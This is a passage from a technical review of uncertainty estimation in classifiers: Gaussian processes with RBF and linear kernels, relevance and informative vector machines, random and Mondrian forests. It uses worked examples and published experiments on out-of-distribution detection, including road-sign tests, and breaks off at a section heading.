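The distinction matters when the uncertainty is used to choose what to label next. In *Introspective Active Learning for Scalable Semantic Mapping*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues had a system request labels for the inputs with the highest normalised entropy, above a threshold of 0.97. With two classes, that means a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. Inputs from the overlap between the classes exceed this threshold as easily as unfamiliar ones, although labelling an unfamiliar input would probably improve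 the classifier more.

Paul, Triebel and colleagues, in *Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates*, used normalised entropy in the same way to filter predictions on laser scans of buildings, trees, hedges and cars. With half of the data held out for testing, they recovered about 60% of the cars at 90% precision. When they trained on only a fifth of the data, the share recovered fell to 27%, while buildings and ground were affected much less. The drop is consistent with a lack of data, since cars were among the rarer classes, but class overlap may also have contributed because the classifier confused some hedges with cars.

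With an RBF kernel, v is distance-aware in the loose sense that it rises away from the training data, but it soon levels off. In the single-example table, v reaches 3.97 at a distance of 2 and can never exceed 4. Beyond a few length scales, v is almost the same for a far input as for a much further one. This hardly matters for raising a warning, provided that the length scale suits the data.

### Linear kernels

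Averaging over the same number of discriminants gives a very different result with a linear kernel. A Gaussian process with this kernel is a distribution over straight-line discriminants, so its behaviour far from the training data is easy to work out.

Take one feature and no constant, so that f(x) = w·x. Suppose that after training, the weight w has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Then m = x and v = 0.25x². Both m and √v grow in proportion to x, so their ratio is fixed:

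| x | Variance v | Probability from the mean alone | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 1 to at least 40 decimals | 0.96 |

Averaging keeps the probability below 1, but the probability still rises with distance and levels off at 0.96, so the classifier is more confident at x = 100 than at x = 3. This is the opposite of distance awareness, even though the classifier averages over infinitely many discriminants and its variance grows without limit.

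The average probability levels off because, at a great distance, almost every line gives a probability very close to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its slope. The average therefore approaches the fraction of lines with positive slope. In this example that fraction is about 97.7%, so the exact limit is 0.977, slightly above the approximate 0.96. The disagreement tends to about 0.16 bits, half of its value in the RBF example.

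More training data in the same place raises the limit. If the variance of w falls from 0.25 to 0.04, only about 3 in 10 million of the weights are negative, and the classifier's confidence is almost 1 even for inputs arbitrarily far away. The extra data are informative about those inputs only if we assume that the boundary really is a straight line.

With several features, the direction also matters, as with the points (10, 0) and (0, 10) in the four-example problem at the start. Grimmett and colleagues use linear discriminants to illustrate the benefit of averaging, and they place the unfamiliar input where the lines disagree. If they had placed it further out in a direction where the lines agree, the averaged prediction would have been confident.

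The variance v of f does keep growing with distance under a linear kernel, so a detector could threshold v instead of the class probability. That would restore a kind of distance awareness, but the detector would then rely on the assumption built into the kernel about how f varies, not on disagreement about the class.

D'Angelo and Henning generalised the point in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), arguing that even exact averaging over a posterior doesn't ensure good detection of OOD inputs, because the model's behaviour on them depends on the kernel. Their main examples were infinitely wide neural networks, for which averaging over all the weights is equivalent to using a Gaussian process. The kernels for common network designs gave uncertainties that did not reflect where the training data lay.

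### Fitted kernels that hide distance

After choosing an RBF kernel, one still has to set ℓ and σ². The usual method is to choose the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior assigns to the observed training labels. If f is always 0, this probability is 2⁻ⁿ for n examples, the same as for guessing with a fair coin. Nickisch and Rasmussen count a fit as successful only if it does better than this. The marginal likelihood involves only the training labels, so maximising it doesn't favour kernels that give uncertain predictions away from the training data.

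The length scale ℓ determines which distances count as far. Nickisch and Rasmussen analyze both extremes. As ℓ goes to 0, the values of f at different inputs become independent, so a training example is informative only about itself. As ℓ goes to infinity, f becomes the same everywhere, so no input counts as far from any other. At a distance of 3, the correlation between two values of f is 0.01 with ℓ = 1 and 0.96 with ℓ = 10.

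Some kernels have a separate length scale for each feature, as Paul and colleagues' does in effect. This is useful when the features differ in relevance, but it can make the classifier's uncertainty insensitive to some of them. Suppose that colour doesn't help to separate cars from bicycles. Discriminants that vary with colour then fit the labels no better than those that don't, and the marginal likelihood tends to be highest when the length scale for colour is very long. With that length scale, a colour that never occurs in training won't make the classifier any less certain about an object.

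For example, if the single-example problem has a second feature with a length scale of 1,000, an input that differs from the example by 100 units in that feature still has a variance of about 2.55 and gets a probability of 0.70, nearly the same as at the example itself. If both features had a length scale of 1, the same input would have a variance of 4 and a probability of 0.50.

The output variance, σ², can fail in a different way. As it goes to 0, all the discriminants flatten towards 0 and the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 everywhere. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, found that the fitted σ² fell as the training set grew, and that it quickly approached zero when the two classes were identical. A value near zero fits the labels of identical classes well, because no discriminant can predict them better than chance. But with σ² = 0.01, disagreement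 far from the data is below 0.002 bits. Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs then looks like randomness in the labels, and neither the probability nor the disagreement separates these inputs from familiar ones.

Kernel distance is also an imperfect measure of novelty. Grimmett and colleagues concede that they can only hope, not guarantee, that the kernel places an unseen class far from the training data. They add that inputs close together in feature space may not be close under the kernel. For an RBF kernel with one length scale, this worry seems overstated, since the covariance depends only on the distance in feature space divided by ℓ. The features are the larger problem. Like the pickup truck in the previous section, a new road sign with nearly the same features as a familiar one will pass as familiar, unless ℓ is so short that ordinary variation among familiar signs looks unfamiliar too.

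### The relevance vector machine

A relevance vector machine (RVM) is a probabilistic relative of the SVM that has a bell-shaped kernel function centred on each of a few training inputs. Its discriminant is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x)

Here φᵢ is a basis function, a bump centred on the i-th retained input, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights have a Gaussian prior, and training drives most of them to zero, so only a few bumps remain. The RVM averages over all plausible values of the remaining weights. It is a Gaussian process with a kernel built from the remaining bumps.

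Far from every bump, all the φᵢ(x) are close to 0, so f(x) is close to 0 whatever the weights are. Its mean and variance are therefore both small. Suppose only one bump remains, with ℓ = 1, and its weight has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5. At the centre of the bump, the probability is 0.94. Three units away, m is 0.03 and v is about 0.00006, so nearly all the discriminants give a probability between 0.504 and 0.512.

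The RVM's probability has returned to 0.5, as with an ordinary RBF Gaussian process, but the disagreement has fallen to zero. The discriminants all give probabilities very close to 0.5, but someone who looked only at the average would think that the classifier had recognised the input as unfamiliar. If the model also has a bias with a well-determined value, even the average probability can be far from 0.5, as with an RBF SVM.

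Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela analysed this defect in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (2005). They fix it by adding a basis function centred on the test input, which supplies the missing variance there. The model then loses much of its sparseness, which was the reason for using an RVM.

The RVM is probably the clearest example of why averaging alone doesn't make a classifier distance-aware. It has a proper prior over discriminants and averages over the posterior, but its disagreement *decreases* with distance. This happens because its basis functions die out with distance, not just because there are few of them. Random Fourier features also replace the RBF kernel with a finite set of functions, but those functions are waves, which don't die out.

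### Computational cost and the Informative Vector Machine

The formulas for m and v contain the inverse of K, a matrix with one row and one column for every training example. With 10,000 examples, K has 100 million entries and takes about 0.8 gigabytes to store in double precision. The time to invert K grows with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Paul and colleagues estimate that their model needs on the order of c·n³ operations for c classes and n examples, because it has a separate latent function for each class.

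Keeping only s of the n examples in the model reduces this to the order of c·n·s². With 10,000 examples and s = 500, that is a 400-fold reduction. Paul and colleagues choose which examples to keep with a method that tends to select those near the class boundaries, where a label changes the posterior most.

The Informative Vector Machine (IVM) makes the choice by measuring how much each example would reduce the uncertainty about f. Triebel and colleagues describe how it builds up a subset of the training data, known as the active set. At each step j, it adds the example k with the largest entropy difference:

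ΔH = −½ log|Σⱼₖ| + ½ log|Σⱼ₋₁|

Σⱼ₋₁ is the covariance matrix of the current approximate posterior, and Σⱼₖ is the matrix after adding example k. The vertical bars denote the determinant, which for a single latent value is the variance. In the single-example problem, the positive example lowers the variance of f at its location from 4 to 2.53, so ΔH is ½ log₂(4 / 2.53), or 0.33 bits. A second example in the same place would reduce the entropy by less, but one several length scales away would again reduce it by 0.33 bits. The IVM therefore tends to select examples far from those already chosen.

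The kernel settings affect which examples are informative, and the active set affects which kernel settings are best, so training alternates between selecting the active set and tuning the kernel. Triebel and colleagues point out that this procedure is not guaranteed to converge, although a few rounds are enough in practice.

How much time the IVM saves depends on how the active set grows with the training set. Grimmett and colleagues used 40% of the training set as the active set. If training time is on the order of n·s², this makes training about six times faster, but the time still grows with the cube of n. With a fixed number of active examples, it would grow only in proportion to n.

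Triebel and colleagues also needed to limit the size of their training set because their system kept adding newly labelled images to it. Once the set exceeded a target size, the system discarded the examples with the smallest entropy differences. This treats the examples as independent. Two near-duplicates can each look dispensable while the other is present, but removing both may lose information. Triebel and colleagues acknowledge this, but saw no drop in performance in their experiments.

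Although the IVM and the RVM both end up with few training examples, they behave differently far from the data. The IVM discards examples but keeps the full kernel. The term k(x, x) in the formula for v is still σ² everywhere, so with an RBF kernel the variance returns to its prior value there. The IVM is less certain near the discarded examples, where v is higher than it would be with all the data. Consistent with this, Grimmett and colleagues observed that the IVM became more confident in both its correct and incorrect predictions with larger active sets.

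They had thought that sparsity might make the IVM worse at judging its own uncertainty, yet it often did better than the full Gaussian process classifier with the same type of kernel. They explain that the two implementations came from different software libraries, and that the IVM's optimiser probably found better kernel settings. If so, the kernel settings mattered more than whether the classifier used all or 40% of the training data.

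## Random forests: votes from a sample of discriminants

A random forest classifies an input by having many decision trees vote. Each tree is a discriminant, so a forest is a multi-discriminant classifier, like a Gaussian process. Unlike a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, a standard forest gives the same prediction just past the edge of the training data as it does a million units further out.

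### Growing the trees

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of splits, each comparing one feature with a threshold (for example, "is x₁ greater than 0.5?"). The answers lead an input to a leaf, and the training examples in that leaf determine the prediction. Each leaf covers a rectangular region of the feature space, and the prediction is constant within that region.

Training starts with all the examples in one node. The algorithm tries the possible splits, keeps the one that best separates the classes by a measure such as the drop in entropy, and repeats this in both resulting nodes. Forest software usually stops splitting a node once all its examples have the same class.

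On the same data, this procedure would produce nearly the same tree every time, so a forest has to add randomness. Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2014), in *Mondrian Forests*, describe two sources of it in the standard method, which Breiman introduced in 2001:

1. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which consists of n examples drawn with replacement from the n training examples. For large n, a given example is missing from about 37% of the samples.
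2. At each node, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features.

A variant called extremely randomised trees skips the bootstrap and instead picks thresholds at random, keeping the best of a few candidates.

Many forests classify by majority vote, as *AMF* (2019) notes. The fraction of trees voting for a class serves as its probability, so a class with 40 of 50 votes gets 0.8. Alternatively, each tree can output the share of each class in its leaf, and the forest averages these shares. The two methods give the same result if every leaf contains only one class. Even a few trees voting for another class pull the probability away from 1, which is one reason forests can be under-confident in detection tasks.

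### Equal votes

A Gaussian process classifier weights each discriminant by its posterior probability, while a forest gives every tree one vote. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that averaging trees this way is not Bayesian model averaging.

Suppose one tree gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on every training example, and another gives it 0.88. With 1,000 examples and equal prior probabilities, the first tree's posterior weight would be almost 6 billion times the second's. A forest counts both trees equally. A Bayesian average would be practically identical to the first tree, so any disagreement between the trees would disappear.

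How much the trees in a forest disagree therefore depends on how much randomness the designer puts in. If the trees were grown without bootstrap samples and with all the features available at each node, they would be identical apart from ties and would never disagree. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, note that a forest's settings influence its uncertainty estimates and call for a thorough investigation of this influence.

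The average vote settles to a fixed value as the number of trees grows, so adding trees makes the estimate more precise without creating more disagreement. If the vote fraction in a very large forest would be 0.5, the vote fraction in a forest of 50 trees will typically be within about 0.07 of that.

### Unfamiliar combinations of features

Suppose 100 training examples of class A are spread over the square where both features, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 0.4, and 100 examples of class B are spread over the square where both lie between 0.6 and 1. A single split near 0.5 on either feature separates the classes perfectly. If each node considers one randomly chosen feature, about half of the trees split on x₁ and half on x₂.

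| Input | Trees that split on x₁ | Trees that split on x₂ | Vote fraction for B | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | B | B | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | B | A | 0.5 | 1 |
| (100, 0.1) | B | A | 0.5 | 1 |
| (100, 100) | B | B | 1 | 0 |

No training example has a high x₁ and a low x₂, and the forest correctly flags the point (0.9, 0.1) as unfamiliar. But every tree assigns (100, 100) to class B, although this point is more than a hundred times further from the data. The trees disagree just as much at (0.9, 0.1) as at (100, 0.1).

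As with boosted trees, every threshold on a feature lies within the range of its training values, so moving an outlying value back to the nearest end of that range changes no tree's prediction. Hence

forest(x) = forest(x′)

where x′ is the point closest to x in the box that spans the training range of every feature. In the example, (100, 100) has the same prediction as (1, 1), an ordinary class B input. A forest can detect unfamiliar combinations of features, but it can't detect distance as such.

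The forest can also fail to flag empty regions within the box. Most algorithms place the threshold midway between the nearest examples of the two classes, so the thresholds here cluster around 0.5. Votes split only in a narrow strip around 0.5, and nearly every tree assigns (0.43, 0.43) to class A, although there are no examples there.

Detecting unusual combinations of feature values also depends on having several features that can each separate the classes. If x₂ were pure noise and each node could choose between both features, every tree would split on x₁ first. In the example, that split would be enough to separate the classes, so an unusual value of x₂ would not affect the vote.

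When many features are useful, an input far from the training data can easily be an unfamiliar combination of feature values too. Suppose ten features each separate the classes, and each tree splits on one of them at random. If every feature of an input is far outside the training range, and each is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the vote fraction is between 0.3 and 0.7 in 89% of cases. A forest could therefore do well on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test with such inputs without being distance-aware. But if someone enters measurements in millimetres instead of metres, all the features become too high together, and every tree votes for B with high confidence.

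### Pure leaves and class overlap

Splitting a forest's total entropy into the trees' average entropy (aleatoric) and their disagreement (epistemic) doesn't work when the trees are fully grown. Each leaf contains a single class, so every tree gives probabilities of 0 and 1 and has zero entropy. All of the forest's entropy then counts as disagreement.

Suppose the labels in some region are coin tosses. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one class, so its vote at a point depends on which few nearby examples are in its bootstrap sample. If half the trees vote for each class, the decomposition gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty. With plenty of data, all of that uncertainty should be aleatoric. Adding examples doesn't correct the error, because the trees grow deeper and the leaves stay pure.

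One remedy is to require larger leaves. If every leaf in the coin-toss region must contain 100 examples, each tree's class share will typically be within 0.05 of one half, and the disagreement among the trees will be only about 0.007 bits.

Another remedy is to smooth the class shares. Shaker and Hüllermeier use the Laplace correction:

p(y) = (n_y + 1) / (n + K)

Here n is the number of training examples in the leaf, n_y is the number with class y, and K is the number of classes. A pure leaf with one example now gives its class a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. The table shows the effect for two classes, when half of the trees put an input in a pure leaf of class A and half in a pure leaf of class B:

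| Examples in each leaf | Trees' probabilities for B | Trees' average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, without smoothing | 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 or 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.92 or 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

With smoothing, the trees disagree little in the coin-toss region because most leaves there are tiny. Disagreement stays high at (0.9, 0.1), where the conflicting leaves each contain about 100 examples, so it again distinguishes an unfamiliar combination from noise. Smoothing does not help at (100, 100), where every tree gives class B a probability of 0.99.

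Smoothing can also make a shortage of data look like noise in the labels. If every tree puts an input in a leaf with a single example of class A, they all give A a probability of 2/3, so the disagreement is 0 and the average entropy is 0.92 bits.

### A measure for individual leaves

Shaker and Hüllermeier also tested a measure that addresses this problem by looking at how much evidence each leaf contains. Let θ be a candidate for the true probability of the positive class in a leaf. Its plausibility is the likelihood of the leaf's labels under θ, divided by the likelihood under the best-fitting θ. The support for each class is then

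support for positive = max over θ of min(plausibility of θ, 2θ − 1)

support for negative = max over θ of min(plausibility of θ, 1 − 2θ)

A class has strong support if some highly plausible θ strongly favours it. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, and aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger. Working this out for a few leaves gives:

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
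|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Epistemic uncertainty falls as the leaf gains examples, and a balanced leaf provides increasingly strong evidence that both classes are equally likely. The measure works even for a single tree, and Shaker and Hüllermeier average it over the trees in a forest.

That average does not reflect whether the trees disagree. At (0.9, 0.1), every tree votes from a pure leaf of about 100 examples, so both kinds of uncertainty are close to 0 in each tree and in the average. The measure detects when a leaf has few examples, but not the unfamiliar combination that mutual information detects.

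### The 2020 experiment

To compare the two measures, Shaker and Hüllermeier trained forests of 50 trees with at most 10 levels of splits. As a baseline they used DropConnect, which randomly removes connections from a neural network each time it makes a prediction. Their ensemble was 50 random versions of a network with two layers of 32 neurons. They trained on 70% of each data set, tested on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

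They evaluated each method by dropping the classifier's most uncertain predictions and checking whether accuracy on the rest rose. It rose with both measures, for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The measures did not differ systematically, and forests and neural networks did not differ much. They show results for only two data sets, one of heart scans and one on diabetes, but report that results on others were very similar.

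The result shows that forests can rank their own predictions about as well as a small neural network. It is weak evidence that the decomposition separates ignorance from noise, since either kind of uncertainty is a good reason to refuse a prediction. The test inputs also came from the same data sets as the training inputs, so the experiment didn't test unfamiliar inputs.

### Ensembles of boosted trees on unfamiliar data

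A later experiment did include unfamiliar inputs, though with boosted trees instead of random forests. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) trained ensembles of 10 gradient-boosted models on 23 data sets with ordered classes, such as wine quality grades. Each tree in a model saw a random half of the training data. For the unfamiliar inputs, they took numerical features from a data set about songs and drew categorical features at random. They then repeated the test with ensembles of small neural networks.

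If disagreement is the right signal for unfamiliar inputs, it should have a higher AUROC than either total entropy or the members' average entropy. It did on all 23 data sets for the neural networks, but on only 16 for the boosted trees. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the boosted trees' disagreement had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than chance, while their average entropy reached 0.87.

*Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* found that disagreement was far better than total uncertainty at detecting OOD inputs. Haas and Hüllermeier copied its test and showed that this advantage isn't reliable across data sets.

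The neural networks were not clearly better at detecting the songs either. Averaged over the 23 data sets, disagreement had an AUROC of about 0.74 for the networks and 0.72 for the boosted trees. On five data sets, the networks' AUROC was below 0.5. One of these was a thyroid data set, where the networks scored 0.17 and the boosted trees 0.95.

The two kinds of ensemble differed most in how well their members' average entropy distinguished songs from familiar inputs. Its AUROC averaged about 0.58 for the boosted trees but only 0.06 for the networks, so individual networks were almost always *more* confident on songs than on familiar inputs. The networks' average entropy was therefore useless as a warning, and disagreement could easily outperform it.

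Haas and Hüllermeier suggest that an OOD input to a tree model presumably ends up in a leaf with mixed labels, which raises its aleatoric uncertainty. The box argument above supports a slightly different explanation. Boosted trees also treat a distant input like the nearest point of the training box, and predictions there may be mixed, contradictory or unanimous. If so, no single uncertainty score should be best on every data set. This is consistent with the results for boosted trees, where the AUROC of average entropy ranged from 0.08 on one data set to 0.97 on another.

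Kanazawa (2025) argues in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* that tree methods are poorly suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty because trees, by construction, extrapolate poorly. His own forest predicts the full distribution of several numerical outputs at once, and he recommends it mainly for aleatoric uncertainty.

### Mondrian forests

Extrapolation is a problem because an ordinary split extends indefinitely beyond the data. In the example, the rule "x₁ greater than 0.5 means B" applies equally at x₁ = 0.9 and x₁ = 100. The Mondrian forest, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2014, restricts each split to the region that contains data.

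Each node of a Mondrian tree stores the smallest box around its training examples. To split a node, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random waiting time, whose average is 1 divided by the sum of the box's side lengths. Large boxes therefore tend to split sooner.
2. Choose a feature at random, with probability proportional to the length of the box along it.
3. Choose a threshold uniformly within the box along that feature.

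The labels do not affect these choices, although the tree stops splitting a node when its examples all have the same class. The split applies only inside the box, and the tree does not specify what happens outside it.

When a new input x reaches node j, it can branch off from the tree instead of continuing downwards. The probability of branching off is

p_j(x) = 1 − exp(−Δ_j · η_j(x))

Here Δ_j is the node's waiting time, and η_j(x) is the distance by which x lies outside the node's box, added up over the features:

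η_j(x) = Σ_d [max(x_d − u_jd, 0) + max(ℓ_jd − x_d, 0)]

The box runs from ℓ_jd to u_jd along feature d. If x had been a training example, the box would have had to stretch by η_j(x) to include it, and splits would have occurred in the added space at rate η_j(x). The formula, which follows from the waiting times, gives the probability that at least one of these splits would have occurred before the node's own split.

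In the two-class example, the first node's box is roughly the unit square. Its side lengths sum to 2, so the average waiting time is 0.5. With Δ = 0.5, the probability of branching off at the first node is:

| Input | Distance outside the box | Probability of branching off |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.05, 1.05) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.39 |
| (6, 6) | 10 | 0.99 |
| (100, 100) | 198 | 1 to at least 40 decimals |

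If x branches off at a lower node, its prediction shifts towards the broader mix of labels in the node above. If it branches off at the first node, its prediction shifts towards the prior, which in the 2014 classifier gives every class the same probability. The tree averages the predictions for all the places where x could branch off, weighted by the probability of branching off at each.

Unfamiliar inputs inside the unit square can branch off further down the tree. The point (0.9, 0.1) is within the first box, but if the first split is at x₁ = 0.5, it moves on to a node whose examples all lie between 0.6 and 1 on both features. The point is 0.5 outside that node's box. The node is a leaf, where the waiting time is infinite, so any input outside its box is certain to branch off.

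Far from the data, every Mondrian tree tends to the same uniform prediction. At (100, 100), the total entropy should therefore be close to 1 bit and the disagreement close to 0, as with the relevance vector machine far from its bumps. The distance awareness comes from the individual trees, so a single tree would have it too. Anyone using mutual information to find distant inputs with a Mondrian forest would miss them.

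### What tests of Mondrian forests found

The 2014 paper measured only accuracy and speed. On three of its four data sets, Mondrian forests of 100 trees were nearly as accurate as standard forests. They can also add new examples without starting again, which made them at least ten times faster than repeatedly retraining a forest as data arrived.

Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2015) tested uncertainty in a follow-up paper on regression, where the output is a number. In *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters*, they trained three kinds of forest on a problem with two features and tested them on inputs from regions without training data. The variance of the standard forest's predictions stayed low in those regions. Extremely randomised trees were less overconfident, but their variance changed erratically. The Mondrian forest's variance rose smoothly with distance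 from the training data and was higher for the more distant of the two test sets.

They also predicted flight delays from eight attributes, such as the aircraft's age and the departure time. Each forest had 10 trees, trained on consecutive flights and tested on the next 100,000. The table gives the root mean squared error, the negative log predictive density (a score that penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution, where lower is better), and how often the true delay fell within the forest's 90% interval:

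| Training flights | Forest | Error | Negative log density | Delays within the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | Standard | 24.1 | 5.06 | 83% |
| 700,000 | Extremely randomised | 24.3 | 6.22 | 72% |
| 700,000 | Mondrian | 26.6 | 4.89 | 90% |
| 5 million | Standard | 39.5 | 6.90 | 80% |
| 5 million | Extremely randomised | 38.4 | 8.41 | 72% |
| 5 million | Mondrian | 40.1 | 6.91 | 83% |

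With 700,000 flights, the Mondrian forest had the largest error but the best uncertainty estimates. With 5 million, it too was slightly overconfident, and it had no advantage over the standard forest on the density score. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues blame changes in the data over time, since errors fell to between 31 and 34 when they shuffled the flights. A change in how delays depend on the attributes would not move flights outside any box, so the forest couldn't detect it by branching off.

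The comparison is also a little unfair to the other two forests, because their intervals used only the variance between trees, which leaves out most of the randomness in individual delays. Some of their overconfidence therefore has nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs. The first test, with inputs outside the training region, is better evidence of distance awareness, but it is a single small regression problem. Neither paper tested whether the Mondrian classifier detects OOD inputs.

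Mondrian forests measure distance by adding up differences across features, so the result depends on the features' scales. In both papers, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues rescaled features to run from 0 to 1. Every feature then counts, whether or not it helps to predict the class. If colour doesn't separate cars from bicycles, a standard forest will rarely split on it and a fitted Gaussian process may ignore it, but a Mondrian forest will still become less certain about an object whose colour is outside the training range.

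The same property makes Mondrian forests less accurate when many features are irrelevant, because random splits waste data on them. On a DNA data set with 180 features, the Mondrian forest was less accurate than the standard one, and it improved significantly when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues kept only the 60 most relevant features. But removing a feature also removes it from the distance, so the forest can no longer detect unusual values of it.

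## Tests on road signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

The comparison between single-discriminant and multi-discriminant classifiers comes from roboticists at Oxford. A robot car that mistakes a traffic light for background does less harm if it is unsure, because it can slow down, look again or ask a person. In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues argued that roboticists should choose classifiers for their ability to be unsure when mistaken, which they called introspection, as well as for precision and recall. In an extended study in 2016, Grimmett and colleagues called a classifier introspective if it is confident when it is right and highly uncertain when it is wrong. They thought averaging over many discriminants was a key part of achieving this.

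They also suggested a stricter standard, under which one in ten classifications with an uncertainty of 0.9 should be wrong. They presumably meant a confidence of 0.9, which would make this ordinary calibration. With two classes, a normalised entropy of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.68 for the more likely class, so a calibrated classifier would be wrong about 32% of the time.

### Unseen road signs

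The group had already compared an SVM with a Gaussian process classifier in 2012. Paul and colleagues trained both, using RBF kernels, on laser scans of buildings and ground, then tested them on trees, hedges, cars and other objects. The SVM assigned most of these to one of the two known classes with high certainty, while the Gaussian process was uncertain about most of them, as measured by normalised entropy.

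For the 2016 test, Grimmett and colleagues used a German collection of more than 50,000 road sign images. They trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, using 200 images of each sign. The classifiers' 200 features measured how well small image patches matched each picture. On 400 new images of the same two signs, all seven classifiers had perfect precision and recall.

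The next step was to show each classifier 200 images of each of five signs that weren't in the training data. Any confident answer would be a mistake, so the ideal normalised entropy was 1. Grimmett and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times with new patches and newly drawn images. The table gives the mean normalised entropy for each sign:

| Classifier | Roadworks ahead | Keep left | 70 km/h | Yield | Right ahead | Average |
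|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVM | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| RBF Gaussian process | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| RBF SVM | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Linear SVM | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| LogitBoost | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

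The original table identifies the signs by picture. This report names them on the assumption that the table's rows follow the order in the text, which fits the paper's remark that the 70 km/h sign caused the least uncertainty.

All four multi-discriminant classifiers had a higher average entropy than any of the three single-discriminant ones, but they were still far from ideal. An entropy of 0.72 corresponds to a probability of 0.80 for one of the two known signs. The RBF SVM's average corresponds to a probability of 0.89, and LogitBoost's to 0.998.

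The random forest and LogitBoost gave very different results, even though both combined 500 learners and normally use decision trees. Disagreement among a forest's trees lowers its confidence, whereas each new tree in LogitBoost can push its single discriminant further from 0 when the classes are perfectly separable. Calibration may also explain part of the difference, because Grimmett and colleagues used Platt scaling for the SVMs but kept LogitBoost's built-in sigmoid.

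### A sign that resembles a training class

The 70 km/h sign and the lorry sign are both white discs with a red rim. Grimmett and colleagues suggest that this similarity explains the classifiers' confidence. On this sign, the forest's mean entropy was 0.394, slightly below the RBF SVM's 0.407, so averaging over 500 trees gave no advantage over a single discriminant. An entropy of 0.394 corresponds to about 92% of the trees voting for the same wrong sign.

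The difference of 0.013 between the forest and the SVM is too small to rank them. The paper lists a "standard error" next to each mean, some as large as 0.24. But a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so its standard error over 40 runs can't be much above 0.08. The listed values are presumably standard deviations between runs. If so, and if the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02.

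By the same calculation, the RBF Gaussian process was 0.15 more uncertain than the forest about the 70 km/h sign. On the yield sign, the forest was the most uncertain of the seven classifiers. The classifiers' ranking by uncertainty therefore depended on the sign, even among those that average.

### Why the linear Gaussian process did well

Gaussian processes with RBF and linear kernels had nearly the same mean entropy on every sign, even though the RBF version becomes less certain far from the data and the linear version can become more certain. This suggests that distance awareness doesn't explain the results, since it should have made the RBF version do better.

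One likely reason is that the test images weren't very far away. Each feature is a normalised correlation between a patch and the image, which always lies between −1 and 1. Every image therefore falls in a bounded region, so the test couldn't show how a linear kernel behaves at great distances. With 200 features and only 400 training images, many directions in feature space were probably also poorly determined, and plausible linear discriminants disagree in those directions.

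The RBF Gaussian process doesn't seem to have treated the signs as very distant either. For an input several length scales from the training data, its probability should be 0.5 and its entropy 1. Its means of 0.55 to 0.93 suggest that the fitted length scale was long enough to make the unseen signs look partly familiar.

The linear kernel did worse in the 2013 version of the test. Grimmett and colleagues then used five classifiers, 400 training images of each sign and ten runs. The table compares the averages over the five unseen signs, with the lowest and highest sign in brackets:

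| Classifier | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| RBF Gaussian process | 0.56 (0.26–0.80) | 0.72 (0.55–0.93) |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.44 (0.16–0.81) | 0.73 (0.57–0.93) |
| RBF SVM | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.51 (0.41–0.64) |
| Linear SVM | 0.30 (0.04–0.64) | 0.47 (0.18–0.71) |
| LogitBoost | 0.01 (0.01–0.02) | 0.02 (0.01–0.06) |

In 2013, the linear Gaussian process was more confident than the RBF SVM on three of the five signs. The RBF Gaussian process was less confident than the RBF SVM on all five, but by only 0.004 on one of them.

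The larger training set in 2013 may partly explain why the linear Gaussian process was so confident, since more data narrow the range of plausible lines. It can't be the whole explanation, because the SVMs' entropies also rose between the two studies, and SVMs don't average over anything. Differences in calibration and other settings may have mattered as much as the number of discriminants.

### Mean entropy is not a detection score

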